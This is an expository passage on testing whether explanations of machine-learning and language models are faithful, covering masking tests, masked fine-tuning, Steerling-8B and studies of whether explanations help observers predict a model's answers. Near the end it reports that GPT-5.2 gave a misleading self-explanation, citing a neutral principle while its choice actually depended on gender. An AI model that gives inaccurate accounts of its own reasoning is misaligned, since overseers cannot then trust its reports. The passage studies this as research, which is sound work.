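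The selector that encodes praise as a period could also pass the existing checks. Removing the period changes the prediction, so the period counts as independently relevant. If the review contains "very good", an explainer that ranked those words first would correctly describe the whole model, because the selector relied on them, but it would fail the test.

Carmichael and Scheirer used simpler models so that the correct explanation would be fully known. Besides the additive models of house prices and digits described earlier, they tested five explainers on 2,000 generated formulas. SHAP did best, but every explainer became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. Typical neural networks contain more interactions than these formulas, so the explainers are unlikely to do well on them.

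Their experiments on real data also cast doubt on judging a LIME explanation by how well its linear model fits the target model's output. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between an explainer's accuracy in reproducing the output and its faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Each correlation was computed from only four or five explainers, but the low values suggest that a linear model can predict the output well while dividing credit incorrectly among the features.

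### Training models to expect masks

Masking would be a fairer test if the model had learned to handle masked inputs. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) propose designing models so that the faithfulness of an explanation can be measured, without requiring the models to explain themselves. They argue that post-hoc explainers have repeatedly failed tests of faithfulness, and that models with built-in explanations usually contain large parts that remain unexplained.

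*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model for a task on both whole and randomly masked texts, so that it learns to treat a mask as missing information. The paper calls this masked fine-tuning and tests whether it worked by masking every word. With no information left, the best a model can do is predict the most common class. Models trained only on whole texts did worse than this baseline, so the masks were misleading them. Models trained with masks matched it.

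Masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on whole texts, and accuracy rose on some tasks. It took about twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two sets of reasoning puzzles. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that people use. But applying it to an existing model requires further training, after which the model may no longer behave as it did before.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a *diffusion language model*, which learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. For each training text, the process picks a masking rate between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and has the model reconstruct the missing tokens. A mask therefore has a learned meaning from the start. The importance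 of an input token is the drop in the output's score when a mask replaces it:

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

where ℓ is the score (the logit) of the output token.

One definition of a faithful explanation has two conditions. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict, within a tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. *Validity* requires the model to have been trained on the kind of altered input that the intervention produces. Masking an ordinary language model's input fails the validity condition, which Steerling-8B's training is meant to satisfy.

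Agreement is automatic for a single token, because αᵢ is the measured change. It can fail for several tokens at once, because training on masks does not remove interactions like the one in "not good".

Steerling-8B has a layer that breaks each output down into human-readable concepts. Its developer, Guide Labs, reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the company's experiments, the penalty for including this layer did not grow as training computation increased. These results mainly concern whether an interpretable model can be capable. They are weaker evidence that Steerling-8B's token scores would beat those of other explainers in an independent test.

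### Perturbation tests on language models

Some tests of explanations for language models keep each word of the prompt with a probability equal to its weight in the explanation. Huang and Chan found that an explainer can score better on such tests just by giving higher weights. Suppose one explainer gives four words weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those weights, 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps an average of 2 words for the first explainer and only 1.32 for the second. The first will usually score better because keeping more of the prompt tends to keep the output closer to the original.

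Their correction raises all of an explainer's weights to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σ wᵢ^α = π

In the example, squaring the first explainer's weights gives both explainers an average of 0.33 and the same score. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π between 0 and 1 and summarise the results in one number per explainer. After the correction, no method was consistently best at preserving the output. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but each trial still gives the model a prompt with some words blanked out, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs remains.

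Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests of this kind are unreliable for language models in general. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Even a small change in form, such as removing a comma, may change an answer for reasons unrelated to meaning. Unnatural prompts can cause a model to refuse to answer. A model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, for example by predicting a sentiment even after every word that expresses one has been removed.

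Some of these problems are manageable. Repeated runs average out the random variation, and removing unimportant words shows how much editing alone affects the output. Answers from memory are harder to interpret. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and given a passage with a sentence that names it. If the model answers "Paris" both with and without that sentence, the sentence was unnecessary, but masking doesn't show whether the model used it when it was there. The model may have ignored it, or it may have fallen back on memory only once the sentence was removed.

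### Predicting what the model will do next

A different kind of test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used students as observers in their study of Anchors. Recent studies use other language models as observers, which makes thousands of trials practical.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature-based explanations with ones that models wrote themselves. They had three language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The feature-based explanations came from a perturbation method called MExGen, and a fixed template turned them into text such as "The model mainly relies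 on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
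| MExGen's evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The important sentence helped much more than an explanation the model wrote after answering, but less than the model's step-by-step reasoning. Single words did not help, probably because a word such as a date means little without its sentence. Fluent wording did not help either.

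However, an explanation can help an observer by providing information about the passage instead of the model. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which would help predict any careful reader's answer. Hong and Roth tested for this by using one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 18.2 points on average in this test, compared with 24.0 when it was used to predict Llama's own answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

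Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger study with 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model made a yes/no decision about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

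gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so their explanations were informative but left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by another model that had made the same decision. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a language model has any access to the process that produces its answers. The two views may be compatible, since a model could describe a rule it tends to follow without observing its own computation. If so, its explanations could predict its behaviour well and still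 misdescribe how it reached a particular answer.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong decision after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, although nothing in its explanation had suggested that gender mattered.
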